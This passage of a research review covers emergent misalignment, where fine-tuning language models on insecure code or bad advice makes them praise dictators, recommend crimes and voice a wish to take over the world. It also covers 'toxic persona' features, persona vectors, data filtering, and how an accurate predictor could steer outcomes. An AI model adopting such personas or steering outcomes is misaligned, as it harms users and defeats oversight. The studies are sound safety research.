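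Sometimes many numbers satisfy the equation. In an example from the 2026 paper, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to a target by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of the target and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Its forecasts would remain perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone can't prevent steering.

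Consequence-invariance rules out some steering. Nothing in the marker's past or the prior favours right over left, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. It can't steer the marker towards a point ten steps to the right, because it would have to steer equally towards the point ten steps to the left. It could still keep pushing the marker back to its starting point, since that policy is symmetrical.

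Real outcomes are rarely symmetric. Swapping two election candidates would change much else in the world, so the symmetry would give less protection in an election. Where several forecasts would come true, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. The people who write those rules then have some influence over which outcome happens.

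## Fine-tuned models that take on a malicious character

The argument that a posterior can model malicious agents safely is about a predictor that nobody has built. Existing language models also learn about malicious characters from their training text. In 2025, researchers found that a little extra training on a narrow task can make a model write as one of these characters, even on unrelated subjects.

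### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and an assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended, but also gave deceptive and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a desire to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

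Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% is the fairer estimate, since Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because their answers were interesting.

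In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect. Another control used nearly identical insecure code, but in conversations where the user wanted it for a security course, and this mostly did not cause the effect either. The difference therefore lay in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Intentions might matter because the examples can be treated as evidence about their author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful assistant hides a flaw in its code 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time, and that the odds are 999 to 1 that the assistant is careful. Each hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of a malicious assistant is 0.71 after two examples and 0.99 after three. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change. Fine-tuning could have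 a similar result if the model already represents both kinds of assistant, though it does not literally perform this calculation.

### Finding the toxic persona

OpenAI researchers looked for such a representation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, without any code. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

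Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information about how a malicious character behaves than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the models they trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

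To find the representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to. The search had four steps.

1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed some of its original training text.
2. They gave the model 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen.
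3. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features, which means adding the feature to the model's activity artificially as it writes. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that told the model to play a character. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

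Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made its answers misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model's answers showed no misalignment. Developers could therefore use the feature as an early warning.

Retraining the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also reduced the share of its answers that were misaligned to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

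Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character reduces the model's error on fine-tuning examples of bad advice. The model also takes on the character's other habits as a result.

### Persona vectors and the texts behind them

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found similar representations in 2025 without an autoencoder. They start with a description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite. They record the model's average activity in each case and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, which can steer a model in the same way as a feature.

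*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the corresponding trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to check datasets for problems before training.

These directions appear early in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from a 7-billion-parameter model at 17 points in pretraining and found usable ones after 0.22% of it. These early vectors still steered the finished assistant, so the later training that turned the model into an assistant had not erased them.

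Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's search in four open models. Steering one model with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features, and found descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. Since the developers haven't published these models' training data, the pages show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

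Fine-tuning on those pages did not reproduce the effect. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than teaching a new one.

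### How general the effect is

The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice caused misalignment in all 12, perhaps because that advice is closer to the test questions, many of which are about harm and safety.

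The coding models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. On average they had acquired 93% of the skill at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment. This timing fits poorly with a simple version of the Bayesian account, in which a model infers early what kind of author it is imitating and then writes code as that author would.

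The security-course control is also less reliable than it first seemed. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment when the code had no innocent explanation, but this difference did not appear in the answers.

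Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal representation to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models simply told to be evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

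They also found that models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on insecure code had nearly unrelated internal directions associated with misalignment, so a single direction is unlikely to be responsible for every case. A character that appears mainly in situations like those in its training would still fit the distance result. OpenAI's study had also already found several features with different effects. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations, while a sarcasm feature led to more factual errors.

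A misaligned model that passes the usual questions after training on 120 good examples may still be misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original examples.

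### What this implies for a predictor of manipulators

Despite these limits, the steering experiments show that language models contain representations of malicious speakers and that strengthening them changes what the models write. These representations were present before fine-tuning, without anyone having to design them. In the models where the effect occurs, training on a narrow task was enough to select them. Other predictors trained on human text probably contain similar representations.

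There is weaker evidence that the predictor contains minds within minds. It can treat a malicious speaker as another type of author, as in the flat-rate account of the kettle reviews. Vetter and colleagues found features that respond to manipulation strategies, but they did not test whether these track the beliefs of the person being manipulated. The researchers who steered GPT-4o described the result as a comically evil character, and plans such as robbing a bank are not subtle. These experiments therefore support version (b), that accurate predictors must compute something equivalent to nested agents, only to the extent that they show models representing kinds of author. They do not support version (c), which requires reasoning as capable as the author's.

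These results also don't show that a Scientist AI would turn malicious. Betley and colleagues trained their model to write flawed code as the assistant, so it could do well in training only by making its own assistant more likely to write such code. A Scientist AI would instead receive a record that some assistant had answered a request with flawed code. It should then raise the probability that this assistant is careless or malicious and forecast more harm from using its code, but nobody has tested whether it would.

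*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) is closely related, though it put examples in the prompt and did no training. When eight examples of harmful financial advice appeared as earlier turns in a conversation, 32.4% of the model's next answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same advice appeared as documents. The results for sports advice were almost the same. This suggests that models can read harmful text without adopting its voice if the format makes clear that someone else wrote it.

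The evidence on training with descriptions is less reassuring. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that a model's assistant could acquire the traits of human characters after the model was fine-tuned on third-person stories about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about misbehaving AI systems to a model's pretraining data, then asked the model what an AI assistant would do in dilemmas. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions related to the documents but did not change on other questions.

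Unlike these models, a Scientist AI would not have an assistant that can acquire traits. But its developers would rely on the network to keep a description of a manipulator separate from the network's own answers, and these experiments show that current networks don't always do this.

### Removing the text or keeping it

The obvious remedy is to remove manipulative text before training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text and varied the amount of added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, from 0% to 25% of the data.

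They expected a model that had seen little toxic text to represent toxicity less distinctly. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores many of them in overlapping directions, and a rare concept gets little space of its own. Suppressing that concept also disturbs others. In a toy network, a rare pattern became easier to separate from the others as its share of the data grew. In the real models, probes recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data had included 4chan.

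The table shows how toxic each model's writing was on one test, scored from 0 to 100. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Method | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

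The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before any remedy, but less toxic after every remedy. Comparing the two at the same steering strength is not entirely fair, because strong steering did more damage to the toxic-data model's ability to predict ordinary text. But medium steering damaged its predictions about as much as strong steering damaged the clean model's, and its toxicity score was still less than half as high. The benefit peaked at around 10% toxic data.

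The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, about 8% of all documents, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models knew little about the subject and performed normally on others. They withstood 10,000 steps of training designed to teach them the missing material, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards. But they could still use the information if it appeared in a prompt.

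O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specific knowledge. Manipulation seems to be mostly a tendency. Filtering might remove specialised fraud techniques, but the pages Vetter and colleagues found were ordinary blogs and fiction, and the persona vector for evil formed very early in training. A filter that removed every villain, dishonest salesman and sarcastic remark would also remove much of literature and journalism.

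Tice and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with adding better examples to it. Removing nearly all discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, reduced them to 9%. In many of these documents the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful action would be. Neither method solves the earlier problem of emergent misalignment, which the added documents did not prevent.

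### Recognising manipulation and producing it

A predictor trained without examples of manipulation will be easy to fool. If it has seen no text by promoters who anticipate suspicion, for instance, it would overestimate the honesty of a kettle review that admits a flaw. A guardrail built on such a predictor would approve messages it should block.

Models seem to use at least partly the same representation to take on a malicious character and to portray one on request. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights associated with a malicious persona. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while a score for portraying a capable bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When Nadaf instead protected an equal number of random directions, that score was 9.56. A model that can't portray a manipulator may also be worse at predicting what one will write, although Nadaf did not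 test this.

Letting the malicious character take over may also damage prediction. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data became less consistent when answering questionnaires in character, and chose more extreme ratings. In one large model, the internal differences between characters also shrank. This weakens an ability that prediction requires, which is representing the manipulator and the victim as different people.

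Keeping the representation and controlling the output avoids both losses, but someone has to maintain the control. Anyone with a model's weights can leave out the steering, and without it Olmo-1B with 10% toxic data is the more toxic of the two, at 49.5 against 41.4.
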